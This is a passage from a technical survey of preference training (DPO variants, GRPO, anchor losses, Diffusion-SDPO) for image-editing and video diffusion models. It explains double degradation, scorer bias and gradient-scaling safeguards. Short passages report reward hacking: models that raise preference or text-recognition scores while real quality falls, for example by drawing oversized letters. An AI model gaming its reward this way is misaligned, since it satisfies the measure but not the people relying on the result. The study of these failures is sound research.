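The model that got better on both images now has the lowest loss, and the one that got worse on both has the highest. The factor discourages getting worse on both images but doesn't rule it out. If the winner's loss rises by 0.2, the total still falls below its starting value of 0.693 when the loser's loss rises by more than 0.3. The SFT term adds a direct pull towards the winner that doesn't depend on the loser.

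The FireRed team reports no ablation of this repair, so we can't tell how much either change helped, or whether double degradation had harmed faces or backgrounds before the repair. Human raters gave the finished model the highest consistency score of the five models they compared, but that model had also gone through the later reinforcement learning and been trained with a separate loss for identity.

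The identity loss addresses what the team calls identity drift, in which edited people stop looking like themselves. During training, the model estimates the finished picture from a noisy one in a single step. A face-recognition network then compares each face in this estimate with the same face in the target picture:

identity loss = average over faces of (1 − cosine similarity)

To make the comparison fair, the method finds facial landmarks in the target and uses them to crop and align both pictures in the same way. It adds the identity loss to the ordinary squared error with a weight that depends on the noise level s, which runs from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise:

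weight = eta · s² if s is below 0.9, and 0 otherwise

The weight is 0.64 · eta at s = 0.8 and 0.09 · eta at s = 0.3. The team reasons that a face takes shape while the picture is still noisy. Later, the noisy input already fixes the identity, so a larger weight would do little to improve it and could spoil fine detail. They don't explain the cut-off at 0.9, but a one-step estimate from almost pure noise is probably too blurred to contain a useful face.

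The team attributes identity drift to relying on squared error alone, not to DPO. Squared error treats a small change to the eyes like any other small change, even if it makes the person unrecognisable. Their report is therefore evidence that both losses can rise during DPO in an editing model, but not that DPO caused the identity drift.

### Fewer structural errors in LongCat-Image

Meituan's team, by contrast, used DPO to repair structure. For the text-to-image model, they generated six images per prompt and had annotators rate each from 1 to 5. Images rated 4 or 5 became winners, those rated 1 or 2 became losers, and the team discarded the 3s. For the editing model, professional annotators picked the most successful of five edits of each source image as the winner and the failed ones as losers. According to the *LongCat-Image Technical Report*, DPO significantly reduced failures such as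 structural artifacts in edited images and also lowered the rate of bad images from the text-to-image model. The report gives no before-and-after figures for either model.

The difference between these pairs and the coat example could explain the result. When the loser is a failed edit and the winner a successful one, the winner usually also preserves the structure better. The FireRed team built its pairs automatically, taking winners from specialised and aesthetically tuned models and losers from the base model. Such winners may look better without being more faithful to the source.

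Meituan's team also modified DPO. They skipped examples with abnormal gradients and added a constraint to keep the model close to the reference model, and they describe these measures as crucial to the gains. That fits the view that DPO needs safeguards, but without figures for plain DPO we can't say how much the measures mattered.

The team traced its main consistency problem to the SFT data. Even slightly looser standards for how well the source and edited images had to align made the model much worse at preserving content, so the team had people strictly filter the data before DPO began. A model that alters faces after DPO may therefore have learned to do so before DPO, and only comparing the same model before and after DPO can show whether DPO caused the problem.

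### Scorers that reward the wrong changes

Automatic scorers often replace human annotators, but they have their own biases. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, studied this in inpainting, where a model fills in a masked part of a picture. They generated 16 candidates for each masked picture, rated them with a scorer, and trained the model with DPO on the highest- and lowest-rated candidates. They repeated this with nine scorers and two models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, using the same training settings.

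HPS v2 favoured bright light, vivid colour and busy compositions with a lot of detail. PickScore favoured dim light, muted colour and simple compositions. BrushNet already produces vibrant pictures, and training on HPS v2's choices made them too bright, too intricate and unnaturally vivid. FLUX.1 Fill produces plainer ones, and the same scorer improved them. The table gives GPT-4's ratings on the benchmark BrushBench, which combine aesthetic quality, structural coherence and agreement with the prompt:

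| Scorer that chose the pairs | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| None (no DPO) | 79.39 | 83.94 |
| Random choice | 79.18 | 83.52 |
| HPS v2 | 79.91 | 84.70 |
| PickScore | 82.73 | 84.19 |
| Average ranking of all nine | 82.17 | 84.63 |

Each scorer worked best on the model whose tendencies it offset. Averaging the two scorers' rankings worked nearly as well as the better scorer on both models, so it is a sensible choice when a model's tendencies are unknown. In longer training runs on HPS v2's choices, several preference scores kept rising while GPT-4's rating fell. Shen and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking helped by biases the scorers share, though they acknowledge that their analysis partly assumes GPT-4 is a good judge.

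HPS v2 and PickScore rate an image against a text prompt without comparing it to the source image. If either were used to choose preference pairs for an editing model, an edit that replaced a woman's face with a prettier one would not be penalized for the change. HPS v2 also favors detail, so it could reward added objects that nobody asked for.

Inpainting can't show whether DPO damages the picture outside the mask, because the comparison with other inpainting models used blending, which restores the original picture there. Ordinary instruction-based editing has no mask at the time of use, so it can't use blending to protect the rest of the picture.

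A scorer can damage layout even when it measures something objective. The usual way to reward correct lettering is to run text-recognition software on the image and compare the output with the intended words. The FireRed team warns that a model can raise its score by drawing oversized characters, which are easier to read but spoil the design. Their reward for the final stage, online reinforcement learning, therefore also checks the position and size of each character once the text is reasonably correct.

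### Unedited regions before and after training

Controlled measurements of unedited regions before and after preference training are rare, and none turned up for DPO itself. The closest comes from Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Region-Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization for Flow-Based Image Editing*. They studied GRPO, an online reinforcement-learning method that generates a group of results for each input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives their results for the editing model FLUX.1-Kontext on 2,465 tasks that add, remove or replace objects. The first column measures how well the edited object matches its description, and the others compare the background with the source:

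| Training | Match to description | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.027 | 24.585 | 0.890 | 0.071 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 21.560 | 24.380 | 0.884 | 0.075 |
| With attention reward | 21.548 | 24.880 | 0.905 | 0.064 |
| With regional noise | 21.572 | 24.950 | 0.902 | 0.060 |
| With both | 21.588 | 25.532 | 0.927 | 0.052 |

Ordinary GRPO improved the requested edit but made the background worse on all three measures. The damage was small. SSIM fell by 0.006, much less than the 0.029 drop that the GPT judge did not detect in *DuET*, although *DuET* used a different model and benchmark. The result shows that training on a score for the whole picture can improve the edit while damaging the background. But GRPO has no fixed losing image to push away from, so we can't infer from this result how large the effect would be under DPO.

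Ouyang and colleagues trace the problem to how GRPO creates its group of results. It varies the starting noise over the whole picture, so the results differ in the background as well as in the edited object. Suppose that within a group, the object's contribution to the reward has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the background's has a standard deviation of 0.4. If the two are independent, the object accounts for only 36% of the variance in the total reward. A good edit can then score below average because its background came out badly. Reducing the standard deviation of the background's contribution to 0.1 raises the object's share to 90%.

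The remedy, RC-GRPO-Editing, varies the noise almost only inside the mask. This makes it clearer which results contain the better edit, and makes training less likely to reinforce accidental changes elsewhere. The attention reward addresses changes that spread during denoising. It measures the attention between the instruction's words and each position in the picture, then divides the average inside the mask by the average over the whole picture. A value above 1 means that attention is stronger inside the mask than in the picture as a whole. The mask is needed only during training.

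The method also improved all five measures on a second editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, where background SSIM rose from 0.772 to 0.973. PSNR rose by only about 1 decibel, so the size of the SSIM increase is hard to interpret. In 800 trials, people chose the best of several anonymous results, picking the trained version of Qwen-Image-Edit 23.0% of the time and the original 12.8%. For FLUX.1-Kontext, the figures were 19.9% and 15.0%.

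*Edit-GRPO* (2026) divides the reward instead of the noise. One evaluator scores how well the edited region follows the instruction, another scores how well the rest of the image is preserved, and each score updates the model only through its own region. In the coat example, the altered face would lower the preservation score without cancelling the credit for the coat.

In *HP-Edit*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep a single score for the whole picture but adapt it to the task. Annotators rated 50 to 100 edits for each of eight tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers then refined a vision-language model's instructions until its scores closely matched the annotators', adding questions such as whether the edit had completely replaced the original object. They removed training cases that already scored 5 and trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 with an online form of GRPO. This raised the average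 score from 4.472 to 4.667, but training with the unfiltered data and a basic scorer lowered it to 4.391.

The reward in HP-Edit is sigmoid(2 · score − 5), so raising an edit's score from 2 to 3 adds 0.46 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.04. If a small change to a face lowers the score of an otherwise perfect edit by one point, the reward barely changes. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the difference can still affect training when all the results are good. On a separate test of whether a model preserves the subject of a reference picture, two image-similarity scores rose slightly, from 0.504 to 0.509 and from 0.749 to 0.755, but neither measures the background separately.

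DPO could use masks too, because its denoising error is already a sum over positions. Each region could have its own label, much as *DenseDPO* labels each second of a video. But a mask can't settle every case, because, as Ouyang and colleagues note, edits involving lighting and reflections can affect areas outside the target region. A red coat may cast a faint red light on the wearer's chin, so the area outside the coat should not always match the source exactly.

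## Adding a term that holds on to the preferred image

The simplest safeguard is to add a loss term, often called an anchor, that grows as the model fits the preferred image less well. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* suggests that the lack of such a term in plain DPO is a key reason for collapse. The anchor can be a penalty that applies only when the model fits the preferred image less well than the reference model does, or a term that always trains the model towards the preferred image, which amounts to SFT.

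### A penalty for falling behind the reference model

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in *Smaug* (2024) to counter likelihood displacement, especially in pairs with a small edit distance, such as two solutions to a sum with one digit changed. Let R_w be the winner's log-ratio, log( p(x_w | c) / p_ref(x_w | c) ), and R_l the loser's. The DPO-Positive loss is

loss = −log sigmoid( beta · [ R_w − R_l − lambda · max(0, −R_w) ] )

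The last term is the original form of the winner-preservation penalty that Liu and colleagues used for video. It applies only when the winner is less likely than under the reference model, and any further fall in R_w then counts 1 + lambda times. If the winner's probability halves, the plain DPO loss still falls below its starting value when the loser's probability drops by more than half. With lambda = 5, the loser's probability has to drop to less than 1/64 of its starting value. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used values of lambda from 5 to 500.

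The penalty discourages double degradation but doesn't rule it out, and it does little to raise the winner's probability. *Rethinking DPO* points out that the loss still reaches its minimum when the loser's probability goes to zero, whatever nonzero probability the winner has. In a toy task with four prompts and four possible responses to each, DPO-Positive stopped the winner's probability from falling but barely raised it.

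The same paper compares DPO-Positive with plain DPO and with DPO plus an SFT term on the language model Qwen2.5. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The last column comes from a separate run that repeated 1% of the training data 100 times, and gives the KL divergence from the reference model:

| Training | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model | KL after 100 repeats |
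|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 | 372 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 | 240 |
| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 | 347 |

DPO-Positive stayed closest to the reference model and helped the small model on both tests, but not the larger model. The experimenters ran each configuration only once, so differences of about a point may be noise. Fu and colleagues also tested DPO-Positive on Stable Diffusion, and their results appear below with the tests of Diffusion-SDPO.

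The large KL for DPO with an SFT term comes from the relative size of the two gradients. The DPO loss weights the gradient of the winner's log-likelihood by beta · sigmoid(−beta · (R_w − R_l)). At beta = 0.1, this weight starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin grows. The SFT term has a constant weight of 1, which is twenty times as large at the start and more later. The run was therefore mostly SFT from the first step, and after 100 repeats the model had nearly memorised the winners. When asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, it produced an endless series of fractions, while the DPO-Positive model wrote out tidy steps but got the wrong answer.

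### Real videos as winners

*Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) added an SFT term to DPO for video. The main tests used a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, which turns a still picture and a caption into a short clip. Training it with plain DPO on 12,000 pairs caused both the winner loss and the loser loss to rise sharply while the DPO loss fell. The clips were clear after 600 steps, but they had broken up into a blurred grid by step 2,000 and were worse by step 6,000. Double degradation therefore also occurs in a video model far larger than SD 1.5.

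Their explanation starts with the DPO loss, which controls neither error separately. They treat the prediction after an uncontrolled update as a random draw from a ball of radius R around the correct prediction. If the current prediction is at distance d from the correct one, the chance that the new one is closer is (d/R)^n, where n is the number of values in the prediction. With d/R = 0.9 and n = 100, that chance is about 0.003%, and a video has far more than 100 values. They conclude that both errors will almost certainly grow.

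This argument is weak because gradient descent doesn't draw random points. It takes small steps from the current prediction, and even a random step would reduce the error about half the time if it were small enough. The overlap between the winner's and loser's gradients is a better explanation, because it gives a reason for the steps to go in the wrong direction.

The second part of the explanation is the weight that the two images share in the gradient, beta · sigmoid(beta · margin). Du and colleagues call it the DPO gradient ratio (DGR) and use it to track how quickly the preference signal fades. A larger beta makes the signal stronger at first but makes it fade faster as the margin falls. At beta = 250, the DGR starts at 125 and drops to 1.7 once the margin reaches −0.02. At beta = 1,000, it starts at 500 and drops almost to zero at the same margin.

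They argue that this rapid convergence drives the model to widen the margin by raising both errors. But the damage should stop as the gradient shrinks, so most of it must happen before the DGR gets small. That doesn't explain the decline between steps 2,000 and 6,000. A possible cause is that they trained with AdamW, which rescales gradients, so even a small gradient can change the weights substantially.

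Their remedy, Reg-DPO, is

loss = DPO loss + r · (model's error on the winner)

The winner's gradient now has a weight of DGR + r, while the loser's weight is still DGR. By default, r equals the current DGR, so the winner's gradient has twice the weight of the loser's.

With an SFT term, the model can learn only what the winners contain, and good winners were rare among generated videos. Annotators took about ten days to score 9,788 pairs, and only 10.9% of the pairs had a better clip that scored at least 4 out of 5 and led by at least two points. Du and colleagues therefore used real footage as winners. They made each loser by giving a video model the real clip's first frame and a caption.

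They first tested these pairs with plain DPO on videos of people. Raters preferred the visual quality of the trained model's clips to the original model's in 278 cases and the reverse in 141, with 75 ties. Against a model trained on the same number of human-labelled pairs, the trained model won 217 comparisons and lost 95, with 183 ties. The human-labelled model was a weaker baseline because matching the number of pairs required including many whose scores were only one point apart.

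### How much weight the SFT term needs

Du and colleagues then varied r, using both fixed values and multiples of the DGR. The scores come from VBench, an automatic video benchmark, and "motion" is its measure of how much movement the clips contain:

| SFT weight r | Training curves | Subject consistency | Aesthetic quality | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.932 | 0.554 | 0.682 |
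| 0 (plain DPO) | highly unstable | 0.933 | 0.556 | 0.682 |
| 25 | highly unstable | 0.933 | 0.552 | 0.686 |
| 50 | moderately unstable | 0.937 | 0.557 | 0.674 |
| 125 | stable | 0.937 | 0.563 | 0.632 |
| 300 | stable | 0.937 | 0.561 | 0.668 |
| 500 | stable | 0.939 | 0.559 | 0.622 |
| DGR / 5 | highly unstable | 0.935 | 0.560 | 0.680 |
| DGR / 2 | moderately unstable | 0.937 | 0.561 | 0.698 |
| DGR | stable | 0.939 | 0.560 | 0.672 |
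| DGR × 2 | stable | 0.938 | 0.560 | 0.658 |

Each row gives the run's best checkpoint, so the table doesn't show the collapse of plain DPO. The clearest result is in the second column, where training became stable once r was about as large as the DGR. Above that level, the winner loss became negative, as it should.

The condition for a single training step suggests why the threshold exists. With the SFT term, the winner loss rises only if g_w·g_l is larger than (1 + r/DGR) · |g_w|². This limit is 1.5 · |g_w|² at r = DGR / 2 and 2 · |g_w|² at r = DGR. If the condition describes these runs even roughly, g_w·g_l was typically between those two values.

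The loser loss also stopped surging, even though the SFT term contains only the winner. Shared weights can explain this, because training on the winner also lowers the loser's error when their gradients point in similar directions.

Du and colleagues wanted a pull towards the winner that would persist after the DGR had faded, but r fades too if it is set to a multiple of the DGR. In the run with r = DGR / 5, r fell from about 25 to zero and training was highly unstable. With r = DGR, r fell only from about 125 to 90, because the SFT term kept the margin from growing out of control.

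The gains in quality are small. The paper's overall score adds up each method's ranks on six measures, so a lead of 0.001 can count as much as a lead of 0.1. Besides the SFT term, these runs had a second safeguard in LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When the experimenters trained all the weights instead, the model often collapsed into grids, solid blue frames or flicker. They found that the choice between LoRA and full training mattered more than the learning rate or beta.

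### How far the result moves towards SFT

A heavier SFT term makes the outcome more like that of SFT alone. In these experiments the effect is easiest to see in the motion scores, because SFT and DPO changed them so differently:

| Task and training data | Original model | SFT | DPO | Reg-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture to video, people | 0.521 | 0.469 | 0.568 | 0.543 |
| Picture to video, mixed subjects | 0.682 | 0.594 | 0.682 | 0.672 |
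| Text to video, mixed subjects | 0.342 | 0.408 | 0.496 | 0.406 |

In both picture-to-video tests, SFT reduced motion even though the winners were real clips chosen to exclude static scenes. Reg-DPO lost some motion compared with DPO but stayed closer to DPO than to SFT. In the text-to-video test, Reg-DPO dropped to the SFT level, losing more than half of the motion that DPO had added.

The ablation covers the second row of this table. With r = 500, the motion score fell to 0.622, about two-thirds of the way from DPO's score to SFT's. The decline wasn't steady, since r = 300 gave 0.668 and r = 125 gave 0.632. The test set had only 500 videos, and the choice of checkpoint adds noise.

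Raters preferred the visual quality of Reg-DPO to that of SFT on all three datasets, by 258 to 142, 203 to 124 and 225 to 120, excluding ties. They also preferred it to plain DPO on all three. The model therefore still learned something useful from the rejected samples, even with the added term weighted heavily enough to keep training stable.

### Anchoring the loser too

Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on a flow-matching image model with 8 billion parameters. The developers report that the model exploited plain DPO by inflating its error on the losers, which often led to what they call representation collapse. Their loss anchors both images:

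loss = DPO loss + 0.35 · (error on the winner) + 0.15 · (error on the loser), with beta = 0.05

An anchor on the loser limits the damage because, beyond some point, making the loser worse raises the total loss. The DPO loss starts at 0.693 and can't go below zero, so widening the margin can reduce it by at most 0.693, while the anchor's penalty grows without limit as the loser's error grows.

With beta = 5, for example, the DPO loss at first pushes the loser's error up with a weight of 2.5. When the margin reaches −0.70, that weight has dropped to 0.15, and the anchor exactly cancels it. If the margin widens further, the anchor becomes stronger than the DPO term, and training starts to bring the loser's error back down.

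Baidu's own settings put beta at 0.05, so the DPO weight starts at 0.025 and can never exceed 0.05. The loser's anchor has a larger weight, 0.15, so the total loss always rewards the model for denoising the loser better. At the start of training, the weights on the two errors are 0.375 for the winner and 0.125 for the loser. As printed, this loss is SFT on both images, with the winner initially counting three times as much as the loser. Without the DPO term, the winner would still count 2.3 times as much.

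The code may scale the terms differently. If it sums the squared errors over the whole image in the DPO term but averages them in the anchors, the DPO term would be much stronger than it is in the formula.

If the formula is right, similar pairs are no longer dangerous, because learning to reproduce the rejected image also helps the model reproduce the preferred one when their gradients point the same way. But the model then learns to reproduce rejected images too, which is acceptable only if they are fairly good. Baidu used high-quality pairs labelled by people and found that a strong base model needed only a few DPO steps. The report gives no ablation of the anchor weights, so we can't judge from the finished model's quality whether 0.35 and 0.15 were good choices.

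### What the winners leave out

An SFT term pulls the model towards everything in the winners, including their faults. This could matter when the winners come from the model itself, as they do in *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Kuwata, Mibayashi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers adapted a font generator to each of four handwriting styles, using 30 real characters per style. The adapted model drew each of 1,333 characters twice, and one annotator picked the better version or discarded the pair.

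Their loss adds two terms to Diffusion-DPO, both computed only on the winners. One is the ordinary denoising error. The other is a perceptual loss, which estimates the finished picture from the noisy one and compares it with the winner using the features of an image-recognition network called VGG. After 200 training steps, two raters scored 39 characters in each style from 1 to 5:

| Style | Pairs kept | Readability, before and after | Match to the style, before and after |
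|---|---|---|---|
| Calligraphy of Etsuzan Tawara | 30 | 3.96, 4.08 | 4.31, 3.87 |
| Brush | 134 | 4.44, 4.55 | 4.12, 3.83 |
| Marker | 122 | 4.49, 4.73 | 4.03, 4.12 |
| Pen | 177 | 4.65, 4.77 | 4.65, 4.68 |

Readability improved in every style, but the two brush-based styles lost some of their character. Kuwata and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of those styles, since training tends to treat fading ink and uneven strokes as noise. They also attribute it to the small number of pairs for Tawara's calligraphy.

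The choice of winners may have contributed too. The annotator put a clean background and correct strokes ahead of style, so a legible character with flat, even ink could win. Both added terms would then teach the model to draw flat, even ink. The study doesn't test DPO without the added terms or SFT on the winners alone, so it can't show which part of the loss improved readability or weakened the style.

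The same problem would arise with SDXL and Pick-a-Pic, because the winners are reportedly worse than SDXL's own images and a constant SFT term would keep pulling the model towards them. DPO-Positive is safer in this case because its penalty disappears once the model denoises the winner as well as the reference model does. The penalty protects the model's existing ability without pushing it to imitate the winner more closely. The lack of that push is a disadvantage when the winners are better than anything the model can produce, as with real video.

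### One weight for every pair

Even with good winners, no single anchor weight suits every pair. Let k be the anchor's weight divided by the DPO weight, so that k = 1 is the default in Reg-DPO. The smallest k that keeps the winner loss from rising depends on how strongly the two gradients overlap:

| g_w·g_l divided by the square of g_w's length | Smallest k that protects the winner |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
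| 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 |

At k = 1, training on the last pair still makes the model worse at the winner. Raising k to 3 prevents this on every pair, but the anchor then supplies three-quarters of the winner's gradient on all of them, including the first, where plain DPO was already safe. The FireRed team's fix combines a heavier winner loss with an SFT term, and it has the same limitation because both weights are constant.

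DPO-Positive avoids some of this waste because its penalty is zero unless the preferred image becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. When the penalty is active, however, it uses the same lambda no matter how strongly the gradients conflict. Fu and colleagues add that the alignment of the gradients varies across denoising steps, so a weight that protects the preferred image at one noise level may be too weak or needlessly strong for the same pair at another.

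## How Diffusion-SDPO scales down the push against the rejected image

Diffusion-SDPO (the S stands for "safeguarded") scales down the loser's gradient, aiming to do so just enough that the winner loss doesn't rise. It calculates a new scaling factor for every pair at every training step, which Fu and colleagues call lambda_safe, the safeguard coefficient. An anchor, by contrast, strengthens the winner's gradient by a constant. Diffusion-SDPO is different from the method in *SDPO* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which is a form of DPO based on importance sampling.

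### The largest safe weight

Suppose training multiplies the loser's gradient by lambda, so that one step changes the weights by −eta · (g_w − lambda · g_l). Plain DPO has lambda = 1. As before, eta includes the weight that both gradients share. For a small step,

change in L_w ≈ −eta · (|g_w|² − lambda · g_w·g_l)

change in L_l ≈ eta · (lambda · |g_l|² − g_w·g_l)

The winner loss doesn't rise as long as the bracket in the first line is zero or more. If g_w·g_l is positive, dividing by it gives the largest safe weight:

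lambda ≤ |g_w|² / (g_w·g_l)

If g_w·g_l is zero or negative, the bracket is at least |g_w|² for any nonnegative lambda, so lambda has no upper limit. Pushing the model away from the loser then either has no effect on how well the model fits the winner or improves it.

The limits are 2, 0.67 and 0.25 for the three pairs used to compare anchor weights, where g_w·g_l was 0.5, 1.5 and 4 times |g_w|². Plain DPO, which uses a factor of 1, is already safe on the first pair. On the third, scaling the loser's gradient down to a quarter updates the model in the same direction as an anchor with k = 3, which scales the winner's gradient up four times. Diffusion-SDPO has the advantage over an anchor of setting a separate factor for each pair.

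### Protecting the winner can cost margin

In practice the method sets the scale to 1 − mu times the limit, where mu is a constant between 0 and 1 called the slack. The table continues the earlier example, with g_w = (1, 0), g_l = (2, 1) and eta = 0.1. The limit is 1/2 = 0.5.

| Setting | lambda | Change in L_w | Change in L_l | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
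| mu = 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| mu = 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| mu = 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.075 | +0.025 |

With mu = 0.5, the model improves on both images but more on the rejected one, so the margin worsens and the DPO loss rises. This can happen because the rule only protects the model's performance on the preferred image.

Only the slack can cause this. At the limit, the loser loss never falls, because (g_w·g_l)² can't exceed |g_w|² · |g_l|². Below the limit, it falls once mu is greater than 1 − cos², where cos is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. In the example, cos² is 0.8, so the loser loss falls when mu is above 0.2. The margin worsens when mu is above 1/3. At mu = 1, the loser's gradient disappears for every pair whose gradients have a positive dot product, leaving SFT on the winner with DPO's shrinking weight.

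Other rules can keep the winner loss from rising while widening the margin. Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its own length, which amounts to setting lambda = |g_w| / |g_l|. The dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths, so to a first approximation, the winner loss can't rise and the loser loss can't fall with this weight. In the example, lambda is 0.45, the winner loss falls by 0.011 and the margin improves by 0.034.

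*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) describes PCGrad, a method for training one network on several tasks. When two tasks' gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the component that works against the other. Applying it to the example, with lowering L_w and raising L_l as the two tasks, reduces the winner loss by 0.02 and improves the margin by 0.12, although the step is about three times as long as at lambda = 0.4. PCGrad changes the direction of the gradients, whereas Diffusion-SDPO needs only one number per pair.

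### Replacing weight gradients with prediction errors

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the combined loss in one backward pass, without needing g_w and g_l separately. The limit requires both, and each has one entry per network weight, about 860 million for SD 1.5. Fu and colleagues call computing them separately infeasible for a large model, though they did it on SD 1.5 as a comparison, and training was about 72% slower.

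Their shortcut uses gradients with respect to the model's prediction instead of its weights. Let e_w be the predicted noise minus the true noise on the noisy winner, and e_l the same difference on the noisy loser. With the factor of one half in Fu and colleagues' losses, e_w and e_l are exactly the gradients of L_w and L_l with respect to the predictions. For a 512 × 512 image in SD 1.5, each has only 16,384 entries, and training already computes them for the loss. The limit becomes

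|e_w|² / (e_w·e_l)

The two limits differ because of how the network turns an error in its prediction into a gradient on its weights. A matrix J, the Jacobian, describes how the prediction changes when the weights change slightly. (This is not the Jacobian that APO uses.) Each image has its own J, and the chain rule gives g_w = J_wᵀe_w and g_l = J_lᵀe_l. The true limit is therefore the output-space limit multiplied by

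rho = ( |g_w|² / |e_w|² ) / ( g_w·g_l / e_w·e_l )

The numerator of rho is how much the network magnifies the winner's squared error on the way to its weights. The denominator is how much it magnifies the overlap between the two errors. If the two are equal, rho is 1 and the shortcut is exact. If the network magnifies the overlap twice as much as the squared error, rho is 0.5 and the shortcut allows twice the safe weight.

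Even when rho is unknown, the output-space rule stops the loser's gradient from growing without limit as its error grows. After scaling, and before any slack is applied, the loser's gradient at the output has length |e_w| / cos, where cos is now the cosine of the angle between e_w and e_l. This doesn't depend on the length of e_l. For example, with squared errors of 0.25 on the winner and 4 on the loser, the unscaled gradients have lengths 0.5 and 2. If the cosine is 0.8, the rule reduces the loser's length to 0.625.

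*Beyond Binary Preference* uses a related rule, which makes the loser's gradient at the output the same length as the winner's, regardless of the angle between them. The rule replaces the loser's target with a point on the opposite side of the current prediction, at a distance equal to the winner's error, and treats that point as fixed during the step. It doesn't account for the Jacobians either.

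### What the slack has to correct

Computing rho would bring back the expense that the shortcut avoids. Fu and colleagues absorb it into the slack instead:

lambda_safe = (1 − mu) · |e_w|² / (e_w·e_l)

Diffusion-SDPO clips the result to between 0 and 1, and sets it to 1 if e_w·e_l is zero or negative. The upper limit means the rule never pushes against the loser harder than plain DPO does.

The slack therefore leaves room for error in the first-order approximation and stands in for rho, which varies between images and noise levels. Fu and colleagues set mu to 0.9 for Diffusion-DPO and DMPO on SD 1.5, 0.2 for DSPO on the same model, and 0.6 for all three on SDXL. At mu = 0.9, the rule starts to weaken the push against the rejected image when e_w·e_l exceeds a tenth of |e_w|². If rho were 1, plain DPO would be safe up to ten times that overlap, where e_w·e_l equals |e_w|².

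On FLUX.1-dev, Diffusion-SDPO used mu = 0.99, and lambda_safe was typically about 0.1, so the output-space limit before slack must have been about 10. Without slack, clipping would have reduced that limit to 1, which is the same as plain DPO. Plain DPO made every score fall at the same learning rate, so nearly all the protection on FLUX came from the hand-chosen mu rather than the derived limit.

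Fu and colleagues also tracked lambda_safe during training on SD 1.5 and on Ovis-U1, a model that both generates and edits images. The values computed from prediction errors closely followed those computed from weight gradients, but the two curves used different values of mu, so part of the agreement comes from tuning. The comparison shows that a constant can correct the overall level of lambda_safe, but it doesn't show that the result is right for any particular pair.

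Slack also can't correct every mistake. Suppose the prediction errors are e_w = (1, 0) and e_l = (0, 1), and the network's Jacobians map them to the weight gradients from the example, (1, 0) and (2, 1). The errors are perpendicular, so lambda_safe is 1 whatever the slack, and training takes the plain DPO step, which raises the winner loss by 0.1. How often this happens in real training depends on the Jacobians, which the method never computes.

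### The algorithm

One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a training pair and compute L_w and L_l as in Diffusion-DPO.
2. Compute lambda_safe from e_w and e_l, and clip it. The reference model's errors affect L_w and L_l but not lambda_safe, which uses only the errors of the model in training.
3. Replace L_l with a version that has the same value but a smaller gradient: L_l(scaled) = L_l(fixed) + lambda_safe · (L_l − L_l(fixed)).
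4. Put L_w and the scaled L_l into the usual DPO loss, −log sigmoid(−beta · (L_w − L_l(scaled))).
5. Update the weights by gradient descent on this loss.

The fixed copy in line 3 has the same value as L_l, so the bracket is always zero and the scaled loss equals L_l. The training software treats the copy as a constant when it computes gradients, an operation called stop-gradient or detaching. Only the L_l inside the bracket contributes a gradient, so the gradient of the scaled loss is lambda_safe times the gradient of L_l. Any gradient through lambda_safe drops out because it is multiplied by the zero bracket.

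Multiplying L_l by lambda_safe directly would be simpler but would distort the weight that DPO gives to the pair. For example, with L_w = −0.3, L_l = 0.1, beta = 5 and lambda_safe = 0.4, the stop-gradient step keeps the margin at −0.4 and the shared weight at 0.60. Direct multiplication would change L_l to 0.04 and the margin to −0.34, which raises the weight to 0.77. The model would then train harder on the pair, as if it had learned less from it. *DPO-Shift* has this side effect because it multiplies the loser's term inside the loss.

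Because of the stop-gradient step, the weights no longer follow the gradient of the loss as written. The update rule itself can therefore worsen the margin, so a rising DPO loss does not necessarily mean there is a bug or that the learning rate is too high.

The rest of the training code stays the same, so the safeguard also works with DSPO and DMPO, where it scales the loser's part of the gradient in the same way. In the code Fu and colleagues released, one option turns on the safeguard and another sets mu.

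### Curvature and the size of the step

According to the model card for the released code, each update "theoretically" doesn't increase the winner's loss, to first order. The derivation supports this when the limit is based on weight gradients and the steps are very small. For a step of ordinary size, the change in the winner's loss also includes a second-order term, ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves.

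At the exact limit, the first-order change is zero, so any upward curvature along the step makes the winner loss rise. Suppose the curvature in the example is 4 in every direction. At lambda = 0.5, the winner loss rises by 0.005. At lambda = 0.4, the first-order change lowers the loss by 0.02 and the curvature adds back 0.004, so the loss falls by 0.016.

Fu and colleagues argue that slack also makes the curvature term less dangerous because it shrinks the loser's part of the step. They prove only that an upper bound on the term shrinks. The term itself can grow. When the loser's gradient points roughly the same way as the winner's, it cancels part of the winner's gradient, so removing it makes the whole step longer. In the example, the step at lambda = 0 is twice as long as at lambda = 0.5, and the curvature term is four times as large. Slack still helps there because the first-order fall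 is larger.

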